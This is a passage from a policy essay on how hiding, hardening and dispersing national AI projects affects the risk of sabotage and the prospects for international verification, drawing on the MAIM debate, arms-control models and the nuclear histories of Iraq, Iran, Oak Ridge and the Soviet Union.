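Outsiders may know a lot about a hardened site and still be unable to get in. An evaluator who normally tests a model over the internet might have to get security clearance and travel to the site. Customers would also have to trust some of the developer's claims about its protection, because the developer will not publish details that an intruder could use. A trusted auditor could check those details, but would be another person a spy might recruit.

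### Redundancy and dispersal

Redundancy means having more than the project needs, such as spare computers, extra power lines or copies of its data at other sites. It removes single points of failure, which are parts whose loss stops everything. *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, gives an example that involved no attacker. On 20 October 2025, a fault at an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia led to more than 6.5 million website outages, by FPRI's count, and disrupted banks, logistics and government work.

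The main cost of redundancy is buying things twice. The spares also have to cover all the inputs that are needed together. *AI Sovereignty* treats chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as separate limits on a country's AI, each of which takes a different time to replace. A developer gains nothing from a warehouse full of spare chips if it has lost its only large power connection.

Redundancy helps against events that destroy or disconnect a site, such as a missile strike, a fire or a mistake. It is much less useful against corruption, because copying a poisoned model to five sites puts the same fault at all five. The project can recover from an old copy only if somebody notices the fault and knows when it began. Extra copies of the weights also give thieves more places to steal them from.

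A developer can build spare capacity without reducing what outsiders know. But dispersing the work can make inspection harder, because inspectors have to watch several buildings instead of one and check that none is missing from the list.

### The case against burying data centres

The most extreme form of hardening is to put the whole project underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that tried this would waste its money. They estimate that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, which adds several years. The total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars, some of it diverted from buying chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be a hard engineering problem, and adding ten times as many chips later would be even harder.

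Rivals could also sabotage the site during the long construction, or threaten something else that its owner values.

Hendrycks and colleagues give these figures without showing a calculation, so the figures are best treated as rough guesses. Even so, they weaken the case for digging. The model of strikes on computing hardware discussed earlier suggests delays of roughly one to five years, so a project that spends several extra years digging may lose as much time as it would have lost to the strikes.

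Their second objection is that fortification unsettles rivals. MAIM restrains states through the threat of sabotage, and a state that makes itself safe from sabotage escapes that restraint. Even a rumour of such a project could convince rivals that someone is about to bid for AI dominance. They compare this with defences against nuclear missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because a protected country might feel free to strike first. They suggest that states reach formal understandings not to fortify their AI projects.

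This argument is strongest against giant bunkers and much weaker against ordinary security such as locks, backups and careful hiring. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect model weights from terrorists, and they say that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. A developer that fixed such weaknesses to keep terrorists out would also hinder foreign governments.

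### Strategies for surviving the race

Two proposals from RAND researchers reverse the argument about vulnerability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI may give its adversaries. Their aim is to avoid disaster during the AI race, above all a ruinous war with China, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

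The term "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy, where riding out an attack meant being able to absorb it without having to fire back at once. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller recall that in the 1950s each superpower feared that a surprise attack might disarm it. By the late 1960s both had arsenals that could survive a first strike, so their leaders had more time to think in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want the same for AI. If a country can lose a data centre without losing everything, its leaders do not have to act immediately on each alarming report.

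Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. First, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Second, the United States would gather as much intelligence as possible about AI programmes abroad. Third, it would keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. The fourth part, which Mazarr considers the most important, is resilience across society, from better cybersecurity to practice in running essential services when systems fail. For AI projects, he includes hiding, dispersal, active defence, hardening and spare capacity. He also wants each side to keep the ability to retaliate, so that no attacker could expect to strike without being punished.

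Mazarr wants to hide parts of the American AI industry but also to know as much as possible about China's. If China adopted the same plan, each country would be trying to see what the other was trying to hide, and the promises of restraint would be harder to trust.

The larger disagreement is about whether a protected AI project resembles a protected missile. A missile that survives an attack lets its owner hit back, which discourages both sides from starting a war. A superintelligence project that survives might let its owner disarm everybody else, if the technology is as powerful as Hendrycks and colleagues expect. Frelinger and Mueller expect a long and uneven transition, and Mazarr expects many small advances. If they are right, no single project is worth a war, and making projects safer from attack should ease tensions. But if one breakthrough could decide the contest, a rival would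 have good reason to fear a project it could no longer stop.

### Resilience with and without secrecy

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Some ways of achieving it fail once the attacker learns about them. For example, if a spy discovers which of the five sites is the real one, the chance of a successful strike returns to 0.8 and attacking becomes worthwhile again.

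Spare capacity can still protect a project after its locations leak. Suppose the developer has three sites at publicly known addresses, and any one of them could carry on the work alone. To stop the work, the rival must destroy all three, at a cost of 90. If each strike has an independent 0.8 chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 0.51, so the attack has an expected value of about 51, which is less than its cost. With only two sites, the expected value would be 64 and the cost 60, so an attack would still be slightly worthwhile. The developer gains by telling its rival about the third site, because a backup the rival doesn't know about cannot deter an attack.

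A developer can announce that it has tested its backups but keep the passwords to them secret. Spreading the work across three sites may not protect it if they all run the same software, because one cheap cyberattack could exploit a shared flaw and stop them all.

Other protective measures depend on companies disclosing more, because a company that hides every attempted intrusion cannot warn the next target. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, wants the US government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, fund research on its security and set up ways for companies and officials to share information.

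Resilience of this kind is also useful if nobody attacks, because a backup can restore a model that an engineer deletes by mistake as well as one that a saboteur deletes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that in a world where AI accidents are normal, even a modest advantage in resilience could become decisive over time.

Cost discourages developers from building spare capacity. Mueller expects private companies to resist sacrificing efficiency unless somebody convinces them it is necessary, and two spare data centres are a very large sacrifice. Keeping quiet about which site matters costs much less, at least at first. A developer that has to pay for its own protection will therefore probably choose more secrecy, and less spare capacity, than would be best for everyone else.

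## Does secrecy make an attack less likely or more likely?

Hiding a project among five possible sites makes it harder to hit. But a rival that notices the concealment will wonder what the developer has to hide and may become more willing to attack. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of attack and on how many harmless projects are also kept secret.

### What concealment tells a rival

Suppose a rival government watches 1,000 foreign AI projects and believes that 10 per cent of them are dangerous to it. Suppose also that 90 per cent of dangerous projects are hidden, as are 30 per cent of harmless ones, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Then 90 of the 100 dangerous projects and 270 of the 900 harmless ones are hidden. Since 90 of these 360 hidden projects are dangerous, learning that a project is hidden should raise the rival's estimate of the chance that it is dangerous from 10 to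 25 per cent. Learning that a project is open should lower that estimate to about 1.6 per cent, because only 10 of the 640 open projects are dangerous.

Now suppose that harmless developers also fear sabotage and hide 90 per cent of the time too. Then 90 of the 900 hidden projects are dangerous, as are 10 of the 100 open ones, so the rival's estimate stays at 10 per cent whether a project is hidden or open.

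These beliefs affect how attractive an attack looks. Suppose stopping a dangerous project is worth 100 to the rival and stopping a harmless one is worth nothing. As in the earlier example, a missile strike has a 0.8 chance of success against a known site and 0.16 against a site hidden among five. A hacker with a stolen password has a 0.8 chance whether or not the site is known. The expected gain from an attack, before subtracting its cost, is the probability the rival assigns to the project being dangerous, times the attack's chance of success, times 100.

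| Situation | Missile strike | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless projects seldom hide, and this one is open | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Harmless projects seldom hide, but this one is hidden | 4 | 20 |
| Nearly all projects hide, but this one is open | 8 | 8 |
| Nearly all projects hide, and this one is hidden | 1.6 | 8 |

When harmless projects seldom hide, hiding makes a missile strike about three times as attractive and a cyberattack sixteen times as attractive. A cyberattack that costs 2 would then be worthwhile against a hidden project but not against an open one.

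When nearly all projects hide, a developer that fears a missile strike is right to hide too, because concealment reduces the attacker's gain from a strike to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Harmless developers would be safer from both kinds of attack if most of them were open, but none of them can bring that about alone.

The rival also does badly when everyone hides, because it cannot tell the projects apart. If a cyberattack costs it 5, it has reason to attack all 1,000 projects, though 900 are harmless. If the cost is 10, it attacks none, not even the 100 dangerous ones.

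The numbers are invented, and real governments may not reason so neatly. A frightened government may treat a lack of evidence as a sign that its rival is good at hiding. According to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), American intelligence agencies did something like this with Iraq before the 2003 war.

### How much can a rival see?

A rival can send spies, buy satellite images and read what the developer publishes, so it does not have to judge a project by how secretive it looks. The MAIM proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues relies on such observation, because a state that means to sabotage only dangerous projects has to know which ones they are. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that rivals cannot tell what a project is doing and how far it has come well enough to do this.

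His first objection is that what spies can count most easily, such as chips, computing power and data centres, may be a poor measure of progress. A better algorithm or a way to learn from less data may matter as much. The Chinese firm DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American competitors. Counting hardware can also lead an observer to overestimate progress. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, Washington might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project.

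Progress may also come in bursts that are too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. A government that receives an alarming but uncertain report can wait for a better one, or it can attack. If it believes that waiting might mean permanent defeat, it may attack even if the report has only a modest chance of being true. Its rival knows this and may decide to strike first.

The third problem Arnold raises is the number of places to watch. He counts at least a dozen American companies working on frontier models, some with several sites. He thinks China has an easier time watching American companies than the reverse, because security at Western companies is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate. But China's leading firms publish many of their models openly, so American analysts can study those.

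Finally, spying can raise tensions. An agent who can see how far a project has come can probably also steal its methods, and the victim cannot be sure which the agent intended. Each side therefore has reason to tighten its secrecy and perhaps to spread false reports understating its progress. Arnold calls such disinformation rational for the state that spreads it, though it would destabilise the relationship MAIM depends on.

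Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say MAIM at least offers ways to manage the danger, such as talks about which activities are unacceptable and, later, inspections. They also dispute how little time there would be, saying that most projections put months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence.

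This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a policy, but Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of what Arnold says about the danger, including that poor visibility could lead states to launch early or mistaken attacks. A developer would face that risk even if no government had adopted MAIM.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) uses the term "breakout time" for the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the level of AI that its rivals will tolerate. Rivals have to detect the attempt and respond before that time runs out. If a breakout takes twelve months, detection takes five and preparing a response takes four, a rival has three months to spare, which it can use to check its evidence. If concealment delays detection by another four months, the response comes a month too late. A rival that expects such a delay has a reason to attack on suspicion alone.

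### Is ambiguity the main danger?

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI exists, while governments know that something powerful is coming but not how close anyone is to it. Her chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues starts from the security dilemma described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which measures one state takes to protect itself can make other states feel less safe. If they cannot tell whether the measures are defensive, they assume the worst and arm themselves, and they may come to prefer a war now to facing a stronger enemy later. She blames this uncertainty for the repeated crises between the United States and the Soviet Union over Berlin, Korea and Cuba from 1945 to 1962.

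Kreps concludes that a fast and visible race to AGI might be safer than a slow and murky one. She also hopes that AGI will eventually help governments predict how their rivals would react in a crisis.

Much of this argument depends on Kreps's assumption that governments and competing companies can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if code and data remain secret. If fear of sabotage drives projects into hiding, that assumption fails, and a faster race would only give rivals less time to correct their mistakes. In the same collection, Miles Brundage objects to speed in any case, arguing that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security.

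Kreps accepts that a state may lose by opening up while its rival stays hidden, and she describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. RAND used the same comparison in a newsletter about a study of the AGI race. In a prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who cannot communicate each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The example of the 1,000 projects is more hopeful, because a harmless developer in it gains by being open as long as most other harmless developers are open too. The prisoner's dilemma fits better if openness gives a competitor valuable methods, because each side will then want to hide regardless of what the other does.

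Clear information can also provoke an attack if the news is bad enough. Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that went to disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. A project that is about to win may therefore be safer if its rival does not know. Rivals distrust secrecy because it is most useful to the projects they have most reason to fear.

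*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an older model of another way that knowing more can do harm. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

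Suppose two teams each think the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, and both know that one of them is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing anything below 0.2. To be sure of winning, the leader must reduce its safety to 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

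Their model covers accidents, not sabotage, and its teams cannot make agreements. It is still a reason not to assume that more transparency is always safer. A developer that sees a competitor close behind may cut its safety work, while one that sees a large gap may feel able to slow down.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that ambiguity about how a state will respond to a threat can be an asset. They point out that the United States might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons but has no exact trigger for doing so, yet no cyberattack has taken down the country's power grid. Kreps, by contrast, is concerned about uncertainty over what a rival's AI can do. A government could leave its response vague and still let others see how far its AI projects have come.

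### When can monitoring satisfy both sides?

If hiding is dangerous, rivals could agree to restrain their projects and let each other check that they have done so. Coe and Vaynman ask why states seldom make such agreements about weapons, even though arming is expensive and an agreement could leave both sides better off. Their answer is the transparency–security trade-off, which they set out in a model of two states, where one might arm and the other tries to find out whether it has.

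In each period, the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action such as a strike, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and then, in secret, whether to invest in new weapons. Opening up lets in inspectors, who improve the chance of catching it; otherwise the monitoring state has only spies, satellites and intercepted messages.

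An agreement offers the arming state a reward for restraint, which it loses if its rival catches it cheating. For an agreement without inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding arming and conflict, which is also the largest reward available. G is how much better off the arming state would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished, and δ discounts future gains. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, either because its rival detects the attempt or because the new weapons become known once they exist.

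As an example with invented numbers, suppose that λ is 0.1, k is 1 and S is 20, ignoring δ. If success is worth 60, the temptation to cheat is 5, and the agreement holds if the chance of detection is at least 17 per cent. If success is worth 160, the temptation is 15, and the chance of detection has to be at least 72 per cent. If spies and satellites alone provide a 30 per cent chance of detection, they are enough when success is worth 60, but the agreement would also need inspectors when success is worth 160.

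That minimum chance of detection is the transparency requirement. An agreement with inspectors (an open deal) also has a security requirement: the inspectors must not learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the agreement. If they would learn that much only above 80 per cent detection, any level from 72 to 80 per cent meets both requirements. If they would learn that much at 50 per cent, no level of monitoring meets both.

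In this model, agreements fail because inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating, and their government cannot credibly promise not to use the other information. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, the two sides could always find a level of monitoring that worked, however tempting it was to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three historical cases, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies or air forces. France wanted inspections to make sure Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

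These cases show that governments worried about the trade-off and often acted on it. They are weaker evidence of how often the trade-off decided the outcome, since a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can say that inspections would endanger its security. Domestic politics also matters. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by social unrest or a change of leader can make arms control possible.

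The model also leaves out one of the main dangers in AI, because its monitoring sometimes misses a real attempt to arm but never raises a false alarm. A rival observing an AI project could easily mistake ordinary commercial work for a bid for superintelligence, and might then punish a developer that had kept the agreement. Better monitoring would have to reduce false alarms as well as detect violations.

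### Is AI in a "dead zone" for arms control?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Warships are large and look different from merchant ships, but cyber weapons are neither large nor distinctive, so Coe and Vaynman expect them to be harder to limit without inspectors. The trade-off also depends on what else inspectors would see, because a military base contains many military secrets while a civilian company's site may contain few.

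*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how cooperation changes when a technology has both civilian and military uses. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military versions look almost the same and because both the economy and the armed forces use it widely. To tell the two versions apart, an inspector has to examine code, training data and how a system is used. Because AI is so widely used, such an inspection could expose valuable commercial secrets and military weaknesses together.

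Nuclear energy avoids the second problem. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about the host country's tanks or aircraft, because nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals to inspect general-purpose AI models the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites.

Their argument is strongest against rules about what AI may do. To confirm that a model will never guide drones, an inspector has to look deep inside armies and companies. A limit on computing in one place would require much less inspection. Barnett and Scher point out that training a frontier model currently takes many thousands of advanced chips, which gives outsiders something to look for. Such a limit would stop working if small groups of chips became enough to build dangerous systems. Barnett and Scher warn that this could happen if an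 existing model needed only a little more training to become dangerous.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards, such as separate hardware or hidden digital marks for AI used in weapons. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from important markets. The standards would help a rival tell a military drone system from a civilian one. They would be less useful for identifying a superintelligence project, which Hendrycks and colleagues fear most, because a company could come close to superintelligence while working entirely on civilian products.

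Vaynman and Volpe expect AI breakthroughs to remain fairly public, because companies want customers to know about them. But they warn that this public activity could serve as cover for military work. A rival that suspects this will not be reassured by the company's openness about its other work.

### Can threats force a project into the open?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that the threat of sabotage can produce transparency. A state that might attack a project has the leverage to demand an inspection, and the project's owner may prefer inspectors to an attack. If they are right, the threat could reduce secrecy in the long run.

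*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this argument circular. MIRI is an American non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. A state can threaten a rival over a forbidden activity only if it can detect that activity, so if it needs inspections to detect it, it cannot use the threat to obtain those inspections. It could threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI instead, but MIRI compares that to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

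Spies and satellites can provide enough evidence to justify a demand for more. For example, they might find a huge new data centre whose owner will not explain it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe a gradual process of this kind, which starts with what each state can do alone and grows into international verification. They think states will not build a system of inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one.

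Coe and Vaynman's model gives one reason this might still fail. A threat of sabotage means the owner has more to lose by refusing an agreement, but it also makes inspections more dangerous to accept. The inspectors would work for a government that has plans ready to sabotage the site, and what they learned would improve those plans. Hendrycks and Khoja might answer that projects are meant to stay vulnerable under MAIM, so that nobody can make a successful bid for dominance. The owner would then have to trust its rival to attack only if the project became dangerous.

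Threats of sabotage can also encourage the secrecy they are supposed to end. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a rival hardens its projects and refuses demands for transparency, other states will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. Like the inference from concealment, this one is sound only if harmless projects seldom do the same. Once threats of sabotage are common, harmless projects have good reason to protect themselves too, so hardening becomes weaker evidence of hostility just as rivals start to rely on it.

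The limited evidence from exercises does not suggest that sabotage ends a race. MIRI reports on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play governments and companies. The United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going, and no combination of spying, cyberattacks and missile strikes that MIRI had seen halted development. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, and players risk much less than real leaders do.

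Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, point out that a stable system of mutual sabotage needs security strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing a model, yet weak enough for rival states to see each other's progress and interfere with it. A developer can aim for that middle level, but it cannot choose who discovers a particular flaw. A flaw that reassures a foreign government by letting it see the developer's progress may also let that government, or someone else, steal the model.

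Deliberate openness would avoid leaving such flaws in place. Barnett and Scher cite the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries allowed one another to fly reconnaissance aircraft over their territory. Unlike spying, such an agreement can specify what outsiders may see. MIRI suggests watching for earlier stages of development, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because they are easier to monitor than the start of automated AI research.

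Barnett and Scher add that agreements against secrecy may have to come early. If the major powers started tracking all AI chips now, any of them would find it much harder to equip a secret data centre later. If they wait until hidden sites exist, inspectors can confirm the chips on a government's list but cannot easily show that the list is complete.

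## What happened in nuclear programmes that worked in secret or under threat?

As far as anyone knows, no government has bombed an AI project to stop it, so writers who try to predict the effects of such an attack often turn to nuclear history. Iraq and Iran are the usual examples of how governments respond to attacks on their nuclear facilities. The American atomic bomb project and the Soviet nuclear power industry provide evidence about how secrecy affects workers' safety.

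### Iraq after the strike on Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre in Iraq. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. After the strike, Iraq could still pursue a bomb made from highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with a greatly increased share of the rare form that sustains an explosion.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used several new Iraqi sources and found that the attack on Osirak had mixed effects. Iraq had no covert nuclear weapons programme before the attack and started one because of it, but the attack also left Iraq with a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build nuclear weapons.

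According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha. By 1987 the programme had begun work on turning its material into a bomb. At least part of the secret work therefore took place at the site Israel had already bombed, so Iraq must have been hiding the work's purpose more than its location. Iraq hid it well enough to surprise the United Nations inspectors who arrived after the 1991 Gulf War, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

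Defenders of the strike say it delayed an Iraqi bomb by many years. Critics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that Iraq would probably have lost its supply of nuclear fuel if it had tried. If the critics are right, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to lead to a bomb, and Iraq replaced it with a secret programme.

Defenders of Israel's 1981 strike can argue more convincingly that it delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq's slower route had not produced one by 1991, when an American-led coalition attacked Tuwaitha again, and the Modern War Institute thinks the programme might otherwise have succeeded. The delay may therefore have mattered a great deal, but only because Saddam invaded Kuwait, which nobody planning the 1981 strike could have counted on. He might also have started a weapons programme even if Israel had left the reactor alone.

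Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at West Point, uses Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful attack makes the attacker less safe in the long term. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes more cautiously that attacks may halt a programme temporarily, but that countries with advanced nuclear abilities may respond by intensifying their efforts. It also warns that attacks can push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

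### Iran after Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm, which researchers identified in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. These fast-spinning machines separate the forms of uranium. Iran replaced the damaged ones and went on enriching. It had already begun building a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, before anyone identified the worm, so Stuxnet cannot be why Iran put that plant underground. Fear of air strikes is a more likely reason.

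Inspections in Iran continued after Stuxnet. Before June 2025, inspectors from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, were still visiting Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. But on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed many times since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites.

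### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

Open attacks had a much larger effect on inspection. The Iranian news site Tabnak published what it says is the text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026 (*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026). According to this text, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which added a legal obstacle to the inspectors' return.

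In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. By then inspectors had visited some sites but not Fordow or Natanz, according to CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile*. A second war began on 28 February 2026. That September inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant but had no access to other facilities, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month, for the first time in 20 years.

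During this time the IAEA lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of how much nuclear material a country has declared and where it is. Its last estimate was that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. A nuclear weapon needs about 90 per cent, and CNA reports that this stock would in theory be enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The whereabouts of 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium are also unknown. If inspectors return and find less than they expect, they may struggle to tell whether the bombing destroyed the missing uranium or buried it under rubble, or whether somebody moved it.

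The attack also interrupted Iran's disclosure of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. They have never seen it. Diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels, but nobody has confirmed its location, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

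None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Before the June 2025 war, the IAEA had no indication of a systematic Iranian programme to build one. In November 2026 it said it could not rule out diversion, but Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. The strikes therefore left Iran's enemies less able to tell whether their fears were justified.

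Iran defends its refusal partly by pointing to the attacks. It has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. In November 2026 Iran argued that it did not have to accept full monitoring while the United States was threatening to attack. When the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about the nuclear programme, Iran said the money might tempt inspectors to spy. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, promised to try to protect confidential information.

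The IAEA replies that no circumstances allow a country to suspend its inspection agreement. But it cannot promise Iran that its findings will not be followed by bombing. The trade-off between transparency and security is unusually stark here, although Iran may also use the threat as an excuse to hide things it would have hidden anyway.

The attackers' gains are also hard to measure. President Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Grossi said they had delayed Iran's ability to acquire nuclear weapons "considerably", but that a country with Iran's knowledge could rebuild. Without inspections, nobody outside Iran can say how far any rebuilding has gone.

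### What the workers at Oak Ridge did not know

During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the atomic bomb, while factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated the uranium for it. Richard Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked. The workers below them did not know what they were making. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*, the Oak Ridge chemist remembers that staff had to call uranium by the codename "Tuballoy" and were threatened with imprisonment if they used its real name.

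The Army knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of purified uranium and that the plant would never hold that much, so it concluded that there was no danger. It did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that split uranium atoms, and that slow neutrons split them far more effectively. Feynman says that a hundredth as much uranium in water could start a reaction whose radiation would kill people nearby.

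The physicists at Los Alamos understood this but did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium. Nobody had both pieces of information, so nobody saw the danger. The Army's policy was to keep all information about the bomb at Los Alamos. That protected the design, but the officers who decided what the workers needed to know did not understand the physics.

The problem came to light by chance. Staff at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there to help, over the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a large tank of uranium solution through the plant, asked whether they would handle the purified material in the same way, and learned that they would. Feynman later went through the whole plant and found the danger was even worse than Segrè had reported. For example, Segrè had noticed large numbers of boxes in one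 room but not the boxes on the other side of the wall.

The staff could fix the problem simply by spacing out the boxes and adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to tell them what to do without explaining why. Feynman answered that people could not follow such rules without understanding them, and that Los Alamos would not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain them. The colonel thought for five minutes and let him explain everything.

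After hearing the explanation, the staff formed groups to learn to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. When Feynman returned a few months later, he pointed at a symbol on a blueprint and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. He asked only to find out whether the symbol meant a valve, but when the engineers traced the pipes, they found a real fault.

Feynman also thought that secrecy slowed the work. At Los Alamos the Army had assigned a group of young technicians to run calculating machines without telling them what the numbers meant. They solved three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to explain the project, they solved nine in three months. Other changes may also have contributed, because Feynman had taken over from a manager who had stopped supervising the work, and the group ran several problems at once. Feynman was a gifted storyteller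 recalling his youth, so his figures are best treated as approximate.

Feynman's account also mentions Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was passing secrets to the Soviet Union. The strict rules at Oak Ridge could not stop him, because he worked at Los Alamos, where the Army had gathered the most valuable information. The rules may still have limited what a spy at Oak Ridge could have learned, but Feynman describes no harm to security from telling the staff there how to work safely.

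### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

The Soviet nuclear industry had an early warning of the Chernobyl disaster. On 30 November 1975 an accident at the Leningrad power station damaged an RBMK reactor, the same type that later exploded at Chernobyl. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs the event mainly from memoirs.

An operator disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down. The crew wanted to restore power quickly, because the station rewarded output more than caution. They pulled out nearly all the control rods, which absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Power rose sharply in one part of the core, a fuel channel burst, and radioactive material escaped into the surrounding area.

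The Leningrad station belonged to the secretive ministry that ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme. Chernobyl, which was still under construction, belonged to the Energy Ministry. The weapons ministry excluded Energy Ministry staff from its investigation of the accident and did not let them read the findings, though they were preparing to run the same kind of reactor. Vitaly Borets, a trainee from Chernobyl, came to the control room the day after the accident and asked to read the shift log, but he was not allowed to because the station's director had forbidden his staff to share such information with people from the Energy Ministry.

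After the investigation of the Leningrad accident, designers added control rods and new automatic protection, and the operating rules required the equivalent of at least 15 fully inserted rods in the core. But the staff at Chernobyl did not learn the nature and causes of the accident, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by its nuclear safety advisory group.

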